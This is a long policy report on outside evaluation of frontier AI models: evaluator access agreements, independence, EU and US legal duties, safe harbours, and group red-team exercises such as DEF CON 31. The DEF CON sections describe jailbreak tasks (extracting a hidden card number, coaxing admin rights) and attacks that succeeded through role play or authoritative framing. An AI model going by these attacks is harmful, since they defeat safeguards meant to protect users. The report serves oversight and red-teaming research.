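"Employee-like access" is vague, since many employees of a large company can see very little. METR wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, which is a better measure. Mother Jones quotes METR's statement in its critique of the November agreements. Altman had also promised to do "the same" as Anthropic, which gives METR's team the access its own risk assessors have.

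OpenAI's terms don't meet either measure. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees point out what evaluators have missed. Her objection is strong because an evaluator who works only from documents has to know which ones to ask for, and the person who could tell them may not be on OpenAI's approved list.

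OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's September phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He has a grievance against OpenAI, but he also knew from the Hugging Face inquiry how such access worked in practice.

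The company replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the groups would have "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

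OpenAI had several detailed proposals to draw on, though nobody has settled a standard. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, had recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports from evaluators at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent problems. A four-month pilot with two reports is a reasonable way to test such ideas, but it's less than GovAI recommended.

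Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are welcome but don't fulfil the pledge. He considers the four groups credible and their questions valuable. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its White House Accord commitments and didn't mention Altman's promise. The accord's clause on outsiders is much less demanding than that promise. OpenAI may well have met the clause, and he fears the company has quietly substituted it for Altman's promise.

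There is some evidence that a limited start can lead to better access. The Hugging Face investigators extended their planned two days to six, and METR's role at Anthropic began with reviewing a single report and grew over a year. OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic in some respects. It has admitted four groups with different specialities, while Anthropic has only METR in its top tier. It also lists source code among the materials it may share, while Anthropic withholds model architecture.

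Still, OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise when it signed the agreements in November. It could still do so in later phases, and the end of Apollo's four months will be an early test. The first phase will look like a cautious beginning if OpenAI then lets evaluators speak to whichever employees they choose, but Korbak's description will be hard to dispute if it renews the same terms.

### How independent the evaluators are

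Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company, rather than METR. The two announced their partnership on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each expected to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic could announce the partnership so quickly partly because it had not settled the details of access and reporting, which ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* described as "still being worked out".

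Accenture and Anthropic had also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, Tom's Guide reports. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's evaluation work directly, though it thought the money should in the long run come from governments or a pooled fund. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore upset a company that is both its client and a commercial partner of its parent, Accenture. Faculty wouldn't necessarily soften a report, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, said evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But readers would have little way to check whether Faculty had softened its findings.

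On the same day as the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted a developer to exclude any evaluator that it owned or governed, that had "other significant commercial business" with it, or that accepted payment dependent on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second of those tests. The signatories also asked for:

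- several evaluators with different expertise, who could say publicly where they disagreed with each other or with company staff;
- openness about methods, findings and the terms of access, and direct contact with company boards;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding; and
- the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

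The signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Stella Biderman and Rumman Chowdhury, who had both helped with the DEF CON exercise. By October there were more than 200 signatories. Some had an interest in the outcome. Employees of METR, SecureBio and Transluce signed in a personal capacity, and a rule against other commercial business would keep out large consultancies that might compete with their employers. The rule still seems sensible, since auditors of company accounts face similar restrictions for the same reason.

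The signatories' own employers haven't insisted on every condition. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed a letter asking for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, but two months later his organisation accepted a list of pre-approved researchers rather than refuse and see nothing.

Goodfire's independence is also in doubt. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could still improve safety, perhaps more than another public report would. But a group that helps OpenAI debug its training runs may later end up assessing its own fixes.

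David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, the Straits Times reports. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It can therefore lose a developer's goodwill without losing income, though it still needs that goodwill for access.

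METR and Redwood were unusually candid about how this dependence affects evaluators. They said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. Nobody had to threaten them for this risk to influence their decisions. Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not a company makes that explicit.

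A fairer arrangement would make it harder for a company to drop an evaluator because of an embarrassing report. It would help to have a fixed minimum term, funding that continues after a dispute, and a public explanation whenever a company ends access early. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will invite METR back.

### What the other signatories had done by December

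Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had until 31 December to hire the outside auditor or evaluator that the accord calls for. Any of them may have hired one without announcing it. Their public positions before the deadline differed considerably.

Google had shown the most interest in outside evaluation, though mostly in forms that limit outsiders' access. In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to which developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, a step he thought might later become mandatory (Business Standard, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*). In August the company tried a "double-blind" evaluation, in which outsiders test a model in a cryptographically secure environment without seeing its weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*,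 present it as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. The method protects trade secrets very well, but evaluators can't use it to learn how staff responded when a model misbehaved in training.

The evaluators' open letter cites posts by Hassabis, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as calls to embed outside organisations. Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Google and Meta had also taken part in METR's study of internal models in February and March, but this didn't give METR a permanent place at either company.

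Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, of SpaceXAI, followed his three-word endorsement by saying that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the responsibility on each company, saying that a company that wasn't confident in a product's safety shouldn't release it. Neither man explained how an outsider would check whether companies were doing this.

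### How much rivals copied each other

Altman matched Amodei's promise within a day, but OpenAI took another nine weeks to sign contracts. By then Anthropic's terms with METR had been public for a month, and OpenAI chose not to copy the rule that employees may speak to evaluators as colleagues. Rivalry evidently produced the promise faster than the access. But Anthropic's agreement gave critics something definite to compare OpenAI's with, and a tester negotiating with another developer can now ask for the same publication clause.

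The order of events doesn't prove that OpenAI would have kept evaluators out if Amodei had said nothing. OpenAI had already invited METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack, and the incidents gave both companies a reason to seek outside help at about the same time. Anthropic had another possible motive, since it had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering, and outside evaluators might reassure investors.

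Government pressure grew between the promises and OpenAI's contracts. The companies signed the accord, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, began an industry-wide investigation. California's lawsuit came too late to have started OpenAI's negotiations, because the company had said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts, but the lawsuit may have affected when or how OpenAI announced them. By November Amodei was also campaigning for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an AI law and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. A company that has accepted evaluators has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its competitors accept them too.

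The other four signatories offer only a rough comparison. They signed the accord without having made a promise as specific as Altman's, so slower progress at those companies would suggest that the accord alone was a weak motive. It wouldn't separate the effect of rivalry from that of the incidents, since OpenAI had experienced both. If Google or Meta hires an evaluator in the last week of December, it may be copying Anthropic or meeting the White House's deadline.

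## Legal duties, and testing without the company's agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted evaluators voluntarily in the autumn of 2026, but developers can't always refuse. A law can require them to hire outside testers or auditors, or let a public authority demand access to their models. Testers can also work without a developer's agreement, using whatever the public can already access.

The European Union has given an authority the power to demand access. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require them nationally. None of these rules allows an outside group to test a model on its own initiative.

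### When the European Commission can demand a model

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind the main chatbots. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model for two reasons. The office can check whether the company is following the act, if the information it has already gathered isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are dangers that come from the most capable models and are large enough to affect the whole EU market. A warning from the scientific panel that advises the office is the most likely trigger.

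The office therefore can't routinely test every new model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office's separate power to demand information the foundation of the whole system. A company that fully answers those demands may never face an evaluation on the first ground.

The Commission can ask for more access than Anthropic or OpenAI has given their evaluators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees have, whereas METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the evaluators do, so that it can't study the tests and prepare its next model for them.

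The Commission chooses the testers, either through a public call or from its scientific panel. A company can object in writing that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but it can't pick a replacement. The Commission must also consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, though it doesn't have to exclude everyone who has had one. These contracts could still count against groups such as Apollo, which got much of their experience by working with the developers.

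Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently withholds access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the AI Act.

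Article 92 also requires the people authorised to represent the company, by law or under its own statutes, to provide the access. The Commission therefore doesn't have to work out whether a cooperative red-team lead can commit her employer. If the company later contests the Commission's preliminary findings, it must attach written proof that whoever submits its response is authorised to do so. The fine is imposed on the company itself.

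### The Code of Practice and its two exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring routine outside tests, but companies can decline to sign it. Those that decline may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers outside testing.

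That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters said they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the act's threshold, which is based on the computing power used in training, might soon cover hundreds of models.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before it goes on the market, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on sale before the Code. The company has to show that the new model creates no materially different danger, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would raise the risk. A company could use this exception for a smaller version of an existing model,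 but would struggle to qualify with its most capable model yet.

The second exception is for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, and explain to the AI Office why no outside evaluator tested it. The exception is realistic, because there are still few evaluators. But the Code doesn't specify whether a company can rely on it when evaluators turned the work down because of bad terms, and a company that dislikes outside testing has some reason to offer bad terms.

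The Code calls for "adequate" access, which can include a helpful-only model, its chain of thought and the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer. It also treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests, as does the AEF-1 standard. OpenAI would have difficulty defending SecureBio's four days with Astra by that measure. But because the Code says "as appropriate", a company could still argue that a particular test doesn't need a particular kind of access.

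Signatories to the Code choose their own evaluators but must explain the choice to the AI Office. They must also assign responsibility for systemic risk at each level of the company. In the Code's model arrangement, a board committee oversees the work and an executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors it. That executive can't also run research or product development. This separation would help an outside tester, because the executive wouldn't be responsible for the launch date. The Code doesn't specify who signs the testing contract.

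The Code is only one way to comply with the law, so a signatory that breaks the Code hasn't automatically broken the law. But the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Illinois and the two California bills

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of companies that build the most advanced models. The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

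The Illinois act applies in full to "large frontier developers". Each must publish a framework, a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, it must also hire an outside auditor every year. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an "independent audit of compliance". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor assesses the company's internal controls.

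The company picks the auditor, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes rules on the auditor's competence, financial independence and payment. Auditors can see unredacted material, although the company may impose security restrictions on them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier have no such guarantee that their findings will be published.

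AB 1405, one of two California bills on the people who do the checking, is about AI auditors. A 2025 draft on LegiPlex defines a "covered audit" as one carried out under a state statute. Because California's frontier law doesn't require audits, AB 1405 wouldn't by itself give auditors access to any frontier model. Another statute would have to settle who hires the auditor and who answers for the company.

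SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would encourage developers to have their AI models certified but not require it. The state would designate private bodies to certify models, and a developer that earned a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm the model caused. That defence might appeal to a company's general counsel, who usually sees outside testing as a source of legal risk. Developers could choose which body to apply to, so they might favour the least demanding one. They would then have to give that body whatever access its certification plan required.

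### The proposed federal law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte. The text dated 22 July still has blanks for its number and committee, and it binds nobody unless it becomes law. The bill would create two levels of outside scrutiny.

Large frontier developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. The auditor would have access to all the records, systems and staff reasonably needed for the audit. The company could restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. It could pay the auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the findings.

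Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. This organization would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the company had followed it. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. It would have to describe any serious limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

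Under the bill, a company that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The lead auditor would certify the results of the annual audit, and the verifier's lead partner would certify the verifier's reports. The developer would have to name a primary contact for official inquiries, but that person wouldn't have to certify the audit.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the protection would also give verifiers less reason to be careful, though a careless one could still lose its licence.

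| Rule | Who is covered | What they must open | Who chooses the tester | Who signs or answers for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models, when the AI Office has grounds | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to weights, code and employee-level access | The Commission | The company's authorised representatives provide access; the company pays any fine |
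| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Adequate access, including versions with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | The company, which explains its choice | Executives and a board committee with assigned duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Unredacted material for the auditor | The company, within independence rules | The company, which faces civil penalties |
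| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that, over 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Records, systems and staff | The company, within independence rules | The lead auditor signs; the company faces penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Unredacted records, systems and staff, with continuing access | The company, from licensed organisations | The verifier's lead partner signs; the company faces penalties |

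### Checking procedures and attacking models

Most of these American rules require an audit of procedures, from which readers may learn very little about how a model behaves under attack. Suppose a company's framework promises that two outside teams will spend three weeks trying to jailbreak each new model. The auditor reads the contracts, checks the dates and interviews the staff who received the results. If both teams worked for three weeks, the company kept its promise, even if one team quickly broke the safeguards.

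A red team hired to attack the same model would find the weakness, but it would probably never know if the company had sent an earlier team home after a week. The auditor would see that in the records. Passing one kind of check therefore doesn't make the other unnecessary.

The company also writes the framework that the auditor checks it against, and a vague framework is easier to follow. The company can also change the framework during the year, so an annual auditor of Anthropic's policy, for example, would have to work out which of its 2026 versions applied on each date. Illinois discourages quiet changes by requiring companies to publish and justify material ones within 30 days. The federal bill's licensed verifiers could go further and judge a framework too weak even if the company had followed it fully.

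Of these rules, the Code of Practice comes closest to requiring red-teaming. Evaluations under the Code must examine how well safeguards work under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and outside evaluators must meet the same standard. Under Article 92, the Commission's experts could attack a model if that suited the evaluation's purpose, but the article doesn't require them to.

### Protection for testers who don't ask

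Someone who attacks a released model without the company's permission risks a ban or, more rarely, a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre et al., March 2024) proposed that companies promise not to ban or sue people doing research in good faith.

The first promise, a legal safe harbour, would commit a company not to take legal action over research that followed its published rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, and the company could offer a proper appeal after a ban.

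*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, covers what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It proposes standard reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security holes, and a central body to pass reports on to every developer affected. The central body would matter most when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, because a tester who warns only one company leaves the others exposed.

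OpenAI responded to a draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its legal protection for security researchers to research on weaknesses in its models, according to Longpre and his co-authors. The extension went further than its 2023 bug bounty but did less about account bans.

The Code of Practice contains the broadest promise so far. After a model's release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against those evaluators for testing or publishing. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks), compared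 with six months for the 2023 DEF CON exercise.

This gives those evaluators much of what Longpre and his co-authors wanted. But the company chooses them using criteria it publishes, so a student who finds a jailbreak on an ordinary account may get no protection from the Code.

### Whether testers need consent at all

A sceptic could say that this negotiation is unnecessary. Criminals attack chatbots without permission, and a tester with the same access can find the same weaknesses, as ChatGPT's first users did. Such findings are also fully independent, because the company didn't choose the tester, set the questions or edit the report.

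This is a good argument for testing the safeguards on released products. The argument is even stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testers can train away the model's refusals, repeat an attack thousands of times and publish without asking anyone, and the developer can't ban them. Neither METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models nor the student trial at SXSW needed a developer's consent.

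The drawback of testing without the company's agreement is that outsiders can't start until the model is public. If they then find a flaw in a downloadable model, the developer can't recall the copies people already have. The company can still fix a closed model after release, but the public will have been exposed to the flaw in the meantime.

Testing through public accounts also misses dangers inside the company. Nobody with a public account could have examined OpenAI's cybersecurity test before it led to the Hugging Face attack. The sceptic's argument against asking permission holds for a jailbreaking contest on released models, but not for tests of unreleased models, models without safeguards, or how a company supervises its own agents.

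### What compulsion might gain and lose

The case for legal duties is strongest where testers depend on a company's goodwill, as METR and Redwood did when they wrote the Hugging Face report. A tester appointed by the Commission doesn't need the company to invite it back. Under the Illinois act, a company can still replace its auditor but must have one.

Companies' record on voluntary commitments also gives some reason to want a law. Wang and colleagues found adequate public evidence of external red-teaming at only half the companies that signed the White House commitments. But a legal duty might not have produced good tests, because a company could have met it with a brief, undemanding exercise.

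Opponents of compulsion worry that once a law sets a minimum, a company's lawyers can advise it to do that much and no more. Mowshowitz fears that in its November agreements, OpenAI substituted the White House Accord's modest clause for Altman's promise. If he is right, a legally binding minimum could replace more generous promises in the same way. But this is a single case, and OpenAI gave its evaluators considerably more than the accord specified.

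A second worry is that companies will share less voluntarily if regulators can use what they share. What an engineer frankly tells a tester might later be used as evidence to fine the company. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European technology policy think tank, treats this as a problem the AI Office can manage by accrediting evaluators and protecting the commercial secrets that companies share with them.

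The feared retreat hasn't happened so far. In the four months after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their most extensive agreements with outsiders. This is weak evidence, because that summer's incidents were also pushing both companies towards openness. The Illinois audits can't settle the question before 2028.

There may also be too few competent people to run the tests a law requires. The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to have expected this, because the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter made a similar complaint about the AI Office, and endorsed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They cited UK AISI as the example to follow, because it had recruited leading experts from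 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without any regulation to enforce. The Commission can now order a company to hand over a model, but it will need equally skilled people to learn much from it.

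## Terms that let competing developers be tested together

The laws in Europe and Illinois deal with one company at a time. To test several rivals under the same rules, organisers still have to make an offer that all of them will accept. The best-known such offer brought eight developers to DEF CON 31, the 2023 hacker convention. Later organisers kept some of that offer's terms and dropped others.

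Whether those terms worked depends on what counts as success. An exercise can succeed in any of these ways and still fail in the others:

- Developers join.
- The exercise runs, and testers get enough time with working models.
- The organisers publish the findings.
- Developers use the findings to improve a model or its safeguards.

Cattell wrote in his recap for the AI Village that the biggest lesson of DEF CON 31 was that people could run a test of several companies' models on that scale. He was right, but that lesson covers only getting companies to join and running the test.

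### What the medical-device lab had shown

Beau Woods's lab, which had brought wary device makers to DEF CON, was part of the BioHacking Village, another of the convention's specialist communities. Hackers there got access to the devices and looked for vulnerabilities, with little further structure. They reported any they found to the manufacturer first, so that it could start fixing them. Once the manufacturer had fixed a flaw, the hackers could write about it publicly and take credit for their part.

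Cattell kept the rule that findings go to the company first, but the rest of the lab's design was a poor fit for language models. Unlike a flaw in a device, a model's tendency to stereotype people may never have a definite fix, so a rule that delayed publication until there was one could keep findings secret indefinitely. The DEF CON 31 terms instead set a publication date about six months after the event. Cattell doesn't explain the choice, but it kept a slow or unwilling developer from delaying publication.

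He also replaced the open-ended hunt with a capture-the-flag contest, in which players choose set tasks from a board and score points. Few visitors had attacked AI systems before, and a board lets beginners pick easy tasks while experts try hard ones.

### The objection behind each term

Cattell explains some of the DEF CON 31 terms and only lists others, so part of the reasoning has to be inferred.

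The developers had suspended their usual bans for the event's access keys, so a thief could have used one to produce harmful material without interruption. Scale AI held the keys, which addressed this concern because most of the developers already trusted it with similar ones. The suspension also let visitors attack the models for a whole session without breaking anyone's terms of service.

Cattell doesn't record who asked for anonymity, but the likely fear was that a newspaper would otherwise use the results to rank the companies by name. He thought hiding the models' identities was "relatively possible" because there were so many of them. Anonymity therefore becomes easier to offer as more companies join. With eight models, a reader can't easily guess which company produced a bad answer, but if only two companies test together, each can work out the other's results by elimination.

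The six-month delay followed the practice for CVEs, the public catalogue entries for software vulnerabilities, and gave developers time to respond before the flaws became public. After ChatGPT's release, developers had been learning about flaws from Twitter.

Secured laptops supported that promise, because players using their own computers could have saved a shocking answer and posted it within minutes. Anyone could still have photographed a screen.

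Fixed challenges addressed a concern of DEF CON's as well as the developers', because many teenagers attend the convention and the organisers wanted tasks that suited them. The developers also knew roughly what the crowd would try, since Chowdhury says in the organisers' Business Wire statement that they were equal partners in designing the challenges, along with the White House and civil society groups. That probably made the event easier to defend to a company lawyer, but it also meant that the companies helped design the tests of their own models.

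The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list all 21 tasks. In one, players had to extract a hidden credit card number. In another, the model played a systems administrator, and the player had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. In a third, players had to get a harmful response without using any technique on the organisers' handout.

The organisers also dropped image generators, which had inspired the event, because disturbing pictures affect people more than text does. But at one of the earlier trials, an open-source model given only the ages of someone's children wrote a detailed story about kidnapping them. For DEF CON, the organisers avoided common triggers and had a therapist on call, but nobody asked for one.

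### Learning to grade at Howard University

A software bug had prevented the organisers from testing the grading at the SXSW student trial. They tried again at Howard University in Washington on 18 July 2023, less than a month before DEF CON. The players generated about 10,000 model responses in an hour and submitted a few hundred for points. About one grader for every five players was enough to keep up with the submissions.

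Cattell concluded that one person could sort the submissions but that final grades needed more than one judge. He couldn't grade several submissions himself because he lacked the cultural background to tell whether an answer was offensive. The event's main attraction was the variety of people taking part, and a more varied crowd needs a more varied panel of judges. DEF CON would also need many more judges. At Howard's ratio, the 156 Chromebooks that players eventually used would have required about 31 graders.

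### What happened at DEF CON 31

About 2,500 people queued on the opening day. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part and exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. Each player had 50 minutes. The three highest scorers won graphics cards worth about $4,500 each.

The platform meant to secure the event caused some of the technical trouble. Early on Friday, Scale's website worked poorly on DEF CON's congested network and used up people's registration codes without creating their accounts. Scale's fix put players' email addresses and passwords into URLs, which were then recorded in security logs. The organisers removed the passwords from their own logs, and Scale assured them it had done the same. The developers' keys were apparently safe throughout.

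The slides list 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702. That is 42%, but the slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, perhaps because some submissions never received a grade.

Players had 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card and 1,668 about getting the model to make arithmetic mistakes, but only 414 about getting it to do something harmful in another language that it wouldn't do in English. The multilingual task produced some of the least data, although it was the one where developers had the most to learn from a varied crowd.

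The organisers planned to give researchers cleaned data that September and to publish a report on the substantive findings in February 2024, which fitted the agreed delay. The report was out by that spring, when OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduced its summary. The report's authors included employees of Cohere and Google as well as Chowdhury and Cattell. All the design partners, including the companies, could review it before publication. The report describes the analysis as independent, but a reader can't tell whether those reviews changed anything.

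They found that the most successful attacks looked much like ordinary use. Asking for a story or a role play often worked, as did speaking with authority about a subject, which could lead a model to agree with something false. People who share personal details in a friendly conversation might therefore get biased or mistaken answers without meaning to attack anything. They also found that the models didn't push aggressive users towards more extreme views, and in a few cases calmed them down.

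### What the terms cost

These findings describe language models as a class, because the dataset didn't record which company's model produced which answer. An acceptance rate of 42% could combine results from one model that resisted four attacks in five and another that failed against most of them. Customers couldn't use the report to choose a product, and nobody could put pressure on the developer with the worst result.

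A ranking would have been unfair anyway, because some developers supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied a model behind extra layers of protection. The company that opened up its least protected model would probably have looked worst. Anonymity protected that company from the comparison, but organisers could also have reduced the unfairness by asking every developer for the same kind of system.

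The developers don't seem to have gained much either. *Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village's announcement of a later event, says that the 2023 contest didn't lead to the discovery of unknown flaws or show how to improve the models, and that the findings from 2023 and 2024 came in formats that vendors found difficult to use at scale. AI Village was advertising a new format, so it had a reason to stress the faults of the old ones. Still, it was criticising its own best-known event, and Cattell's recap doesn't name any change that a developer made because of the 2023 contest.

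The report suggested that developers could use the conversations as a benchmark for how often a model refuses or becomes toxic. But the conversations averaged about ten turns, which makes an attack hard to replay on a different model. That model will answer the first message differently, and the later messages may no longer make sense. Cattell advised later organisers to limit the number of turns on easier tasks.

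### One open model in 2024

At DEF CON 32, the AI Village had participants examine OLMo in depth instead of testing several models. The Allen Institute for AI releases OLMo with downloadable weights.

The organisers say that letting people look for any departure from the model card uncovered novel failures, which the 2023 challenges had not done. They also found that some of the evaluations behind the model card were faulty and could give false assurance about how the model behaved. CSET, whose research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer won the challenge, considered the attention to process a step in the right direction.

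Publishing the data was also simpler, because the event tested one openly released model and the organisers had no competing developers' identities to protect. A copy of AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* describes it as containing all the raw data from the event, including every request to OLMo.

The plan for the third event was to use several models and pay people who found gaps or errors in the evaluations themselves. An evaluation combines a set of inputs with code that checks the outputs, so a developer can run it again after changing a model. That would suit developers better than transcripts.

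### Government conveners in the United States and Singapore

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account of three exercises that Humane Intelligence helped run with government bodies in the autumn of 2024. The first was an online contest linked to a pilot of ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing AI risks. Its 457 participants tried to make three language models give harmful food advice, plan nonsensical trips or reveal film spoilers.

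The organisers then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, on 24–26 October. Organisers usually approach developers, but here companies applied to have their products tested, and the organisers judged each application against set criteria. Four companies took part with office software built on generative AI. The testers also assessed how useful NIST's own list of AI risks was as a guide for red-teaming.

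Companies joined and the exercise ran, but the official report didn't come out. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the testers had found 139 new ways to get past AI safeguards. In *unofficial publication* (2025), on a Williams College blog, a participant confirmed that the report they had written never appeared. The participant pointed to the date, January 2025, when the administration changed, but didn't state a conclusion.

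Neither account shows who stopped the report or why, and there's no sign that the four companies did. NIST published a separate report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, so it hadn't suppressed all of that year's work. The participants evidently had no effective right to publish on their own. A contract with the developers wouldn't have helped if it left the decision about publication to a government partner.

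Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its test of four models for cultural bias, run in November and December 2024 with experts from nine Asian countries. According to a Straits Times story on Magzter, the developers had responded to an open call, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were not among the models tested. The story doesn't say whether either company declined.

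IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists the participants as Anthropic's Claude, Cohere's Aya, Meta's Llama and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. IMDA says the companies had signed up through agreements, but anyone can download versions of Aya, Llama and SEA-LION, so Claude was the only closed model of the four. AI Singapore was also the partner institute for Singapore's team, so it helped with the exercise that tested its model.

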